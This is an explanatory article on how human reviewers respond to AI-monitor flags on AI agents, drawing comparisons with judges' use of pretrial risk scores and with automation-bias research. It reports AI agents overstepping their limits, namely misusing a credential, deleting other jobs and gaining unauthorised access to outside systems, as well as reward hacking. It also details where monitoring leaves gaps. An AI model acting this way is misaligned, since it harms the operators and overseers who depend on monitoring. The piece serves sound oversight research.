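# How human reviewers respond when one AI system flags another

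## How AI monitors, court risk scores and human decisions work

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions or written reasoning and flags anything that looks suspicious. A flag means that the case may involve deception or other misbehaviour. A human reviewer then looks at the case and decides whether to dismiss it or escalate it. Escalating means treating the flag as serious and sending the case on for investigation or action.

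AI companies use monitors because they have handed much of their internal work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by writing code, running commands and operating other software. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the risk that an agent helping with safety research or model training could abuse its access, for example by sabotaging research into how dangerous AI systems are. The agents produce far more text than any staff could read, so a monitor screens it first and people read what it flags.

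How well human review of AI flags works depends on both the monitor and the reviewers, and researchers know much less about the reviewers. Few studies have measured how people respond when one AI system flags another. There is a longer record from courts, where American judges have for decades seen statistical risk scores before deciding what to do with a defendant. Like flags, these scores are advisory.

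### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to repair some software. The agent repairs it, but in the process uses a login credential for a purpose the engineer never intended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4.6 did such things very rarely, though slightly more often than the previous model.

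A transcript records what the engineer asked, what the agent wrote and which commands it ran. A monitor reads the transcript afterwards. This is usually called offline monitoring because nothing intercepts the action as it happens, so the agent has already used the credential by the time the monitor raises a flag.

In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as its monitor, with instructions to look for misaligned actions, meaning actions at odds with what an AI's users or developers want. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. Each time it ran, it reviewed all the earlier steps of the task, so it covered more than a tenth of everything the agents did. It raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week.

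The credential case is now one of those 10,000. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards flagged cases that match common sources of false alarms, then condenses the remaining transcripts into summaries over several rounds. Finally, an AI control researcher, who specializes in keeping AI systems safe even if they work against their operators, reads the summaries and around 20 transcripts a week.

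Twenty transcripts against 10,000 positives is one in 500, so if a person judges a case at all, they usually judge an AI-written summary of it. Anthropic does not say how many positives the filter discards, so it is unknown how many reach the researcher even as summaries.

Anthropic tested its monitor on transcripts that researchers had built to contain attacks. The monitor flagged 91% of 187 subtle ones and at least 98% in two easier or smaller sets. Anthropic did not run the same test on the filter that screens flagged transcripts before a person sees them. If the filter discards any flagged transcripts from the subtle set, less than 91% of that set reaches a person. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing the share of attacks the monitor flags without the share that reaches a person.

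By April, Anthropic was running two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only what the agent produces, and the second also reads what the agent received. The first flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. Anthropic kept the filtering and summaries, and increased the number of trajectories (transcripts of whole tasks) that people read to about 50 a week, which researchers escalate as needed. The second edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has an appendix on monitoring internal use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of that edition, people were still reading about 50 trajectories a week, and roughly half of the text from the common agent tools passed through the second monitor at some point.

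OpenAI runs a similar system on its own coding agents. The monitor, which in March 2026 was a version of GPT-5.4, receives the agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning. OpenAI says higher-severity cases go to a person within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported that the system monitored tens of millions of agent sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. The site reported no alerts from real use at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

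These figures are much lower than Anthropic's 10,000 a week, but the two companies count different things. Anthropic counts all positives before any filtering, while OpenAI counts only alerts that its monitor rated moderate. The gap therefore doesn't show that the two companies' agents behave differently.

People also exercise judgement after a case is escalated. When Anthropic's staff find strange behaviour, they weigh several factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. A major problem can get a task force, as happened with reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. A rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe is less likely to get one, so the credential case might well be recorded and taken no further. Anthropic has not evaluated how good these follow-up investigations are. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour,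 but is less sure about subtler kinds that leave no conclusive evidence.

People also check agents' work outside this pipeline. When an agent at Anthropic wants to run a command that is not on the user's approved list, the software usually asks the user first. Anthropic calls this review weak, likely because the vast majority of these requests are harmless and users stop checking them carefully. This is the company's informal observation, not an experiment, but it comes from skilled staff who know what the check is for.

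### What a flag contains

Flags vary widely in how much information they carry. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that produces detailed ones. After each response, Claude assesses the conversation and states whether the request looks harmful, the kind of harm, its priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the assessment. The system looks for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by agents, but its human reviewers have much the same job as people who review flags on agents.

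OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a much sparser alert. The alert identifies the affected request and may name a category of concern, though the field for the reason can be empty. Whoever is responsible for the task must then compare what the agent did with what they wanted it to do. OpenAI says a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. It does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent failed to follow its instructions.

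A reviewer given a priority score and a sentence of explanation starts from a conclusion and checks it, while a reviewer given a bare alert has to search the records or ignore the alert. A reviewer who escalates the credential case after reading only its summary has accepted the monitor's suspicion, the filter's decision to keep the case and the summariser's choice of which details to mention. If the summary leaves out that the engineer had authorised a similar login a week earlier, the reviewer has no way to know that a detail is missing.

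### How a pretrial risk score works

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a number or category indicating how likely the defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. The Public Safety Assessment is one of the most widely used. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now named Arnold Ventures, funded its development, and Kentucky began using it statewide in 2013.

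The assessment needs no interview. A court or pretrial services employee looks up nine facts:

- the defendant's age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
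- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

Each fact adds a fixed number of points. The points determine two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

The scores can be calculated by hand. For example, a 21-year-old defendant faces a non-violent charge, already had another charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. On the scale for missing court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the recent missed date 2. The total is 4 points out of 7, which converts to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total is 7 points out of 13, which converts to a score of 5. The violence warning requires 4 points and this defendant has 2, so it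 stays off. A score of 5 means that, in past data, police rearrested people in this group more often than people in lower-scoring groups, not that the defendant has a five-in-six chance of rearrest.

Most courts then attach a recommendation to the scores. Local officials draw up a grid with one score along each side, and the cell where the defendant's two scores meet gives a level of release, such as no conditions, regular check-ins or close supervision. The recommendation arrives on the same sheet of paper as the scores, but it combines their estimates of risk with a policy choice about how much risk the county will accept. A judge can accept the estimates and still think the policy too harsh or too lenient for a particular defendant.

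The judge reads the sheet, hears the prosecution and the defence, and decides. The law allows the judge to depart from the recommendation in either direction, and the reason may be something the nine facts don't show. For example, a judge may hold someone despite the grid's recommendation to release them because the police report describes a threat to a witness, or release someone with a high score because they missed their court date while in hospital.

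### Why courts are the comparison

Much of what psychologists know about people and automated advice comes from volunteers who make pretend decisions for small payments. Judges are trained professionals who do this work every day, and their mistakes deprive people of their liberty or expose others to harm. Reviewers of AI flags are also specialists with something real at stake.

Courts also keep records that can show the risk score, the recommendation and the judge's decision. For defendants who are released, later records show whether they returned to court and whether police arrested them again. Researchers can use these records to measure how often judges depart from the recommendation, in which kinds of case, and with what results. AI companies publish no such figures for their reviewers.

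Court risk scores are only partly comparable to AI monitors. In a court that routinely uses risk assessments, nearly every defendant gets a score, low or high, and the judge decides every case. But a person reviewing AI activity sees only the cases that the monitor and the filter pass on.

### Deference, over-reliance, under-reliance and override

Deference means relying on the machine's output, wholly or partly, in place of one's own judgment. It is hard to observe because a reviewer who escalates a flagged case may have deferred to the monitor, or may have read the transcript and reached the same view independently. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know what the reviewer would have done without the flag.

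Observers can see whether the reviewer followed the flag or overrode it by deciding against it. If the truth about the case later comes out, each decision falls into one of four cells, based on whether the reviewer followed the flag and whether the flag was right.

| | Reviewer follows the flag and escalates | Reviewer overrides the flag and dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag right: misbehaviour occurred** | Correct escalation | Under-reliance |
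| **Flag wrong: false alarm** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is following the machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, whatever the cause. A reviewer can over-rely because of laziness, time pressure, or a false alarm that looked convincing on all the available evidence. Automation bias is one particular cause, a tendency to accept automated output and neglect the evidence against it.

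Reviewers may also override selectively, meaning they override flags in some kinds of case and not in others. For example, a reviewer might dismiss nearly every flag about credentials, having seen dozens of innocent ones, and escalate nearly every flag about deleted files. The reviewer may have a good reason, such as that credential flags really are mostly noise, or a bad one, such as that deleted files are merely more alarming to read about.

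### Trusting the monitor's silence

All four cells begin with a flag, but the monitor never flags most of what agents do. People still rely on the monitor in those cases whenever they take the lack of a flag to mean that nothing went wrong. This differs from responding to a flag because the reviewer has no case to open and no evidence to check. Usually there is no reviewer at all, only a general belief that things are fine.

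A reviewer may see no flag because the agent behaved well, the monitor read the transcript but missed a problem, the filter discarded the flag, or the monitor never read the transcript. Suppose a monitor reads half of all transcripts and flags nine in ten of the bad ones it reads. Out of 100 bad transcripts, it would flag 45 and leave 55 unflagged, 50 of them because it never read them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that illustrates the last cause. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. The report also describes a longer gap in a different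 safeguard. For about eleven months, traffic from the company's data-labelling contractors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the logging of flags, so the lack of logged flags was not evidence that no dangerous requests had been made. The company later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

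Even a more thorough search can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the open internet, and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then ran a first-stage scan over about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first that no comparable incidents remain, because Anthropic made it deliberately broad and it found the cases the company already knew about.

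People disagree about how much it means when a company's monitoring finds nothing. In February Anthropic noted that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the catastrophes it worries about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to this kind of reassurance because the company did not notice its models' unintended internet access until a large retrospective review, and he sees no reason to assume it would notice something worse. The objection is sound, but it bears more on what Anthropic was monitoring than on how well its monitor detects problems. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

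OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported. GovAI points out that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a monitor can catch everything they report and still miss subtle misbehaviour.

### Why a follow rate cannot show over-reliance

The easiest thing to measure about flags is the follow rate, the share that a reviewer escalates. A high follow rate does not by itself show over-reliance. In an invented example, two reviewers each see the same 100 flags, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

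| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags followed, of 60 | 54 (90%) | 46 (77%) |
| Wrong flags followed, of 40 | 26 (65%) | 34 (85%) |
| All flags followed, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct overrides | 14 | 6 |
| Mistaken overrides | 6 | 14 |
| Total errors | 32 | 48 |

A and B both follow 80% of flags, but A can to some degree tell right flags from wrong ones, while B is more likely to follow a wrong flag than a right one. Escalating every flag without review would produce 40 errors, all of them false alarms. A's review reduces that to 32 and B's raises it to 48, so the company would do better to escalate everything than to have B review the flags.

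The follow rate hides this because it is a weighted average of two other rates. Write *p* for the share of flags that are right, *h* for the rate at which a reviewer follows right flags, and *w* for the rate at which they follow wrong ones. Then

follow rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Suppose a reviewer follows 80 of 100 flags, and 60 of the 100 are right (*p* = 0.6). The share of wrong flags the reviewer follows, *w*, can be anywhere from 50%, if they follow every right flag, to 100%, if they follow only two thirds of the right ones. Calculating even this range requires knowing *p*. If all 100 flags had been right, the same 80% follow rate would include no over-reliance and 20 cases of under-reliance. A follow rate therefore cannot show over-reliance unless someone also finds out which flags were right.

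Counting missed cases and pointless investigations equally is probably wrong for AI oversight. A's overrides avoid 14 pointless investigations but miss 6 real cases. If a missed case is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a pointless investigation (14 divided by 6), escalating everything is better than even A's decisions. Missing an agent that is sabotaging safety research could easily be more harmful than that. But a team that reads 50 trajectories a week cannot investigate thousands of flags, and every false alarm it pursues takes time from other work. Whether a given amount of over-reliance is a problem therefore depends on how harmful missed cases are and how many flags the team can investigate.

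Earlier research suggests three predictions about reviewers' errors. Reviewers may follow flags too readily and escalate false alarms that they would have cleared if they had judged the evidence themselves. They may instead overrule or ignore flags, including correct ones, because they trust their own judgement more or have seen too many false alarms. Or their opinion of the monitor may matter less than their situation, so that they choose the option they expect to bring the least blame, or accept the outcome that would follow if they did nothing.

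## The case that reviewers will follow the monitor too readily

People who expect reviewers to over-rely on monitors start from how long checking takes. Reading a long transcript to find out whether a flag is justified might take half an hour, while accepting the monitor's one-sentence explanation takes seconds. If the monitor has been right about most earlier cases, accepting its explanation will usually be correct, so the reviewer has little reason to search for evidence that the next flag is wrong.

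On this view, even sensible, diligent reviewers gradually come to rely too much on a monitor when it is usually right and their time is short. The harm comes in the few cases where the monitor is wrong, which are the cases the company employs reviewers to catch.

### How a good aid makes people stop looking

The theory comes from research on pilots, plant operators and doctors. The machine's output usually arrives before the person has examined the evidence, so they start with an answer and search less. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. Because the machine is usually right, searching less usually does no harm, and the person searches even less next time.

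In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the problem to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling, and both experts and novices do this. In a 2012 review of computerised advice in medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians sometimes abandoned a correct decision after receiving wrong advice.

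A reviewer who follows a wrong alert may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. For example, one reviewer escalates the credential case without opening the transcript. Another reads that the engineer had authorised the login, but assumes the monitor must have detected something else. Making the transcript easier to open might help the first reviewer but would not help the second.

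Researchers also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Trusting a monitor when it flags nothing leads to errors of omission, but they can also happen in a flagged case, for example when a reviewer examines the credential that the monitor marked and misses a deleted log file further down.

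### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka and two colleagues published a test of both errors in 1999, and Skitka gives the full design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

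Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could therefore have caught every error by glancing at the gauges and map.

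| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed about 3% of the unannounced events. Students with it missed about 41%, and they also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them on the 88 events it handled correctly. An organisation that looked only at total performance would have rightly concluded that the aid was worth having, but might never have noticed the new errors.

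The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time on each measure. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which suggests that telling reviewers a monitor makes mistakes is not enough to make them check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task also made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

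In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs who shared responsibility for watching the instruments made no fewer errors of omission than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference to errors of omission or commission. The type of training affected errors of commission but not errors of omission.

These participants were students who had a few seconds to respond while using a joystick, whereas a reviewer reading transcripts can stop and think. Studies of doctors are more relevant, because doctors are trained, have more time and know that mistakes matter.

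*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

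Evidence from ordinary medical practice is less dramatic. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the wrong label in most cases but accepted it in a quarter, and a tenth of all cases led to unnecessary treatment. Accepting the wrong label resembles following a false alarm from a monitor.

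### Checking answers from a more knowledgeable model

The students could read the gauges and the radiologists could read the images, but reviewers of AI agents may have a harder job, because the monitor may be better than they are at interpreting the code. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people check an AI system's answers to questions outside their expertise.

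In the first of two experiments, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each one alone, questioned a language model about it, and then answered again. The model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

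Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better to copy its answers than to question it. That sounds like under-reliance, but the published totals show that people made both kinds of error:

- The model was wrong on 192 questions. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of them, or 37.5%, and failed to correct the other 62.5%.
- The model was right on 576 questions. Participants ended with the right answer on about 473 of them, or 82%, and did not on the other 18%, even though the model had it.

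They therefore corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but missed the right answer on about 103 questions that the model had answered correctly. The second number is larger only because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the model was wrong, the typical participant did not correct it. Some of the 72 corrections owed little to the participant's scrutiny. The model had answered all 72 questions wrongly when the researchers prepared them, but in 20 of the conversations it supported the right answer and did not openly contradict itself later.

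Participants could tell good answers from bad ones to some degree. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and an argument from OpenAI's GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They earned $17.50 per question, and some could earn another $15 for each correct answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers' final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time.

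After 20 minutes of paid research of their own, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people found support for one claim in the AI's argument and became more confident in the whole argument.

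The experiment found that confidence rose, but the explanation for the rise is an inference. Online sources may encourage some of the same mistakes that GPT-4 made, in which case an unbiased researcher would also have grown more confident. A comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer could help to settle this, but the experiment had only ten such people. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other participants.

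If the explanation is right, it applies easily to flags. A monitor might claim that an agent used a credential to hide its actions. The reviewer opens the transcript, finds that the agent did use the credential, and feels that the flag has been confirmed. But the agent's use of the credential was never in doubt, and the reviewer has learned nothing about why the agent used it.

### When following the machine means accusing someone

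Following a flag, unlike following an exam answer, means treating someone or something as a suspect. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when an algorithm flags someone as lying.

Researchers asked volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and used the statements to train a lie-detection algorithm. The algorithm was right 67% of the time. It correctly labelled 81% of the lies, but it also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

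The researchers then divided 2,040 other people into four groups of 510, and each person judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. They earned a bonus for a correct judgement.

| What judges received | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| The algorithm's prediction, without asking | 30% | 56% |
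| The option to buy the prediction for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |
| The option to buy it, but the request was always refused | 23% | 48% |

The algorithm increased accusations by more than half and changed whom people accused. Among judges who saw a prediction without asking for one, 40% accused the writer after a "lie" label and 13% did so after a "truth" label. Just under a third of judges who could buy a prediction did so, and they followed it far more closely, accusing 85% of the writers labelled as liars and 6% of those labelled as truthful.

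One possible explanation is that people who buy a lie detector are already inclined to accuse. The group whose requests the researchers refused provides a test. Judges there who had asked for a prediction accused 28% of writers and the others accused 21%, a difference that could be chance. The buyers may still have had more faith in algorithms, so the experiment does not show that asking for advice makes anyone more deferential.

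The buyers are the best evidence here for over-reliance, because they followed an algorithm that was wrong a third of the time. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a later paper on lie detection, notes that the researchers never told participants how accurate the algorithm was. But most people who saw a "lie" label without asking for it declined to accuse, even though following the algorithm every time would have raised their accuracy from 56% to about 67%. They followed "truth" labels much more readily, 87% of the time. This suggests that people overseeing AI may defer more to a monitor's all-clear than to its flags.

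In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found a similar reluctance to accuse. They showed 373 people ten statements each, with verdicts from a fictitious AI system on a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth. When the system's verdict was "lie", people moved an average of 19 points towards truth. When the verdict was "truth", they moved only 5 points towards lie. People also moved further from "lie" verdicts as the system's stated confidence rose.

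Part of that last result may come from the scale, because a verdict near the end leaves more room to disagree than one near the middle. But how far people departed from "truth" verdicts did not grow significantly with confidence, so the scale is unlikely to explain everything. Rejecting the verdicts also made people less accurate. People using a version of the system that was right 89% of the time separated lies from truths less well than the system alone.

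Both experiments are evidence against the simple prediction that people accept whatever a machine tells them, but it is unclear how well they apply to AI agents, because the accused was a person. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute people's reluctance to accuse partly to the harm of false accusations, which damage the reputation of the accused and may lead others to hold the accuser accountable. An AI agent loses no bonus when someone escalates its transcript, and few people would blame the reviewer for damaging its reputation. If people hold back because accusations harm the accused, reviewers should follow flags on agents more readily than these participants followed "lie" labels. This is a guess, because nobody in either experiment judged an AI system.

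### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In these experiments, people remain as able to check as before, but are tempted not to when they have the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that the work of oversight reduces people's ability to check.

Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. An operator needs skill and a current understanding of the situation to step in when a machine fails. People keep both by doing the work, which the machine now does. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice, and the failures that remain are rare and difficult. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents face the same problem, because they approve long streams of actions they did not plan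 and gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad one.

They also speculate about how this could affect training. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing confident, oversimplified plans, which would make the overseers' judgement even worse.

The evidence is strongest for the early parts of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research from several fields on loss of skill and vigilance among people who rely on automation. They also cite a study of experienced developers, who trusted a coding agent to do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The claim that months of supervising agents makes someone a worse supervisor is an inference from such findings, and nobody has shown that the training loop occurs.

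One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen. That reply is weaker for reviewers of flags, who usually read about actions afterwards and can take their time. Reviewers could still lose practice, because a researcher who mostly reads AI-written summaries seldom sees misbehaviour in a raw transcript, and needs that experience to notice when a summary is wrong.

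The nearest evidence from inside an AI company comes from Anthropic, which has noticed that staff who approve agents' commands show little caution. Most users have also set the software to approve code changes and simple commands automatically, so nobody checks those. This fits the theory well, since the agents' requests are nearly always harmless. But these people are deferring to the agent that asks to act, not to a monitor that has flagged it.

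### Oversight as a reason to trust a faulty tool

If reviewers mostly follow the machine, their presence can do harm even when it changes no decisions. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that mandate human oversight of these algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require.

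Green argues that the policies instead help an agency defend a tool that critics consider inaccurate or unfair. The agency promises that a person will review every decision, but the reviewer misses most of the tool's mistakes, so the faults remain. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the reviewer. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

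The first half of this argument rests on experiments like those above, but laboratory studies of reviewers can't test the second half, that oversight rules make faulty tools seem legitimate, because it is a claim about politics and institutions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share the concern in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

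AI companies could create the same illusion unintentionally. A company could truthfully reassure people that humans review what its monitors flag, even if those reviewers agreed with every flag. That reassurance is little evidence of safety unless the company also measures what its reviewers catch.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a prominent example of the kind of rule Green criticises, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They object that such rules contain little about whether people can realistically do these things at each decision. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong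 instructions, which is a reason to doubt that awareness alone is enough.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It does not include monitoring an AI company's own agents, so Article 14 matters here mainly as a model that other rules might copy.

### What the view predicts for flags

If this view is right, reviewers will escalate many false alarms that they would have dismissed after reading the same transcript without a flag. They will do so more often when they are busy, when they see only a summary, and when the monitor has a good record. Over time they will spend less effort on each case while agreeing with the monitor as often as before. In flagged transcripts, they will also miss problems that the monitor did not mention. A company could test all of these predictions, but none of the experiments above did so with an AI monitor and its reviewers.

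The predictions about false alarms depend on the flags usually being right. If nearly all flags turn out to be harmless, reviewers would dismiss them out of the same habit that leads staff to approve commands without much thought. Most of the thousands of flags that Anthropic's monitor raised each week in February must have been false alarms or fairly minor, since the company had found nothing in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. Filtering removes some false alarms before a person sees them. The better it works, the more the remaining flags will deserve trust and the less carefully reviewers may check them.

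The most serious objection is that studies of courts have found little sign that judges simply follow risk scores. Judges frequently override the recommendations, even though judges are busy and following a ready-made score would be easy. They may still rely on the scores too much, since a judge who often overrides recommendations may follow them in the wrong cases. But frequent overrides are hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced professionals stop using their own judgement once a machine gives them an answer.

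## The case that reviewers will overrule or ignore the monitor

The main reason to expect reviewers to overrule or ignore the monitor is what happened in courts. Kentucky and Virginia gave judges risk scores with recommendations, hoping that fewer low-risk defendants would go to jail. The judges kept the final say, and overall they jailed about as many people as before.

People who expect AI reviewers to behave the same way start from the fact that a professional knows things a machine doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, point out that a risk tool uses only recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, while a judge can also consider things outside the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Similarly, a reviewer may know that the credential an agent used belongs to a shared test account. Knowing better than the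 machine in a few cases gives people a reason to trust their own judgment in every case.

They also rarely find out when that trust was misplaced. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who detains someone against the tool's recommendation therefore never finds out if that override was wrong. Likewise, a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag about subtle sabotage may never learn of the mistake, but will notice the time lost to every false alarm they investigate.

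On this view, people attend to a tool at first because it is new and they have just been trained on it. But nothing happens to them if they ignore it, so they drift back to their old habits. The tool's influence should be greatest at the start and then fade. Under the theory of over-reliance, by contrast, people should check less and less as they get used to a good tool.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

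Kentucky had used some form of algorithm inconsistently in pretrial release decisions since the 1970s. A law that took effect in June 2011 made the risk assessment mandatory and attached a recommendation to it. If the tool rated a defendant low or moderate risk, the judge was to release them immediately without requiring money as security. This was only a "presumptive default", so the judge could decide otherwise.

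Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied what happened next. The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. She said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Counting only release without bail understates how many people go free, because some defendants pay their bail. In a later policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) measured the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released on any terms. The law raised that share from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the default, so the law achieved 4 of a possible 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years the share had fallen below where it started. The gap between the two measures suggests that many of the people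 who benefited at first would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. The law saved them money but did not much reduce the number of people in jail.

The brief also reports that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed the default in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

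The evidence that the law changed anything comes from comparing defendants before and after it took effect. A sudden jump at that date probably came from the law, since judges and defendants do not otherwise change overnight. But the law covered all of Kentucky at once, so there was no similar group of defendants in the state to show what would have happened without it. If police had stopped arresting people for minor offences in the same months, for example, the remaining defendants would have faced more serious charges on average, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

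A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence about the gradual decline in release rates than about the initial jump, because crime, policing and the judges themselves can all change over four or five years. Kentucky also switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, halfway through the decline. Release rates certainly fell, but the comparison can't show that they fell because judges lost interest in the scores.

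The two-thirds figure is more reliable because it only counts decisions, but a count of overrides does not show what judges would have done without a recommendation. Kentucky judges rejected most of the recommendations, yet the recommendations did change some of their decisions.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia is a better test, because only some defendants received scores and they can be compared with the rest. In the 1990s the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison space, its legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and asked a sentencing commission to design a risk score to identify the safest ones.

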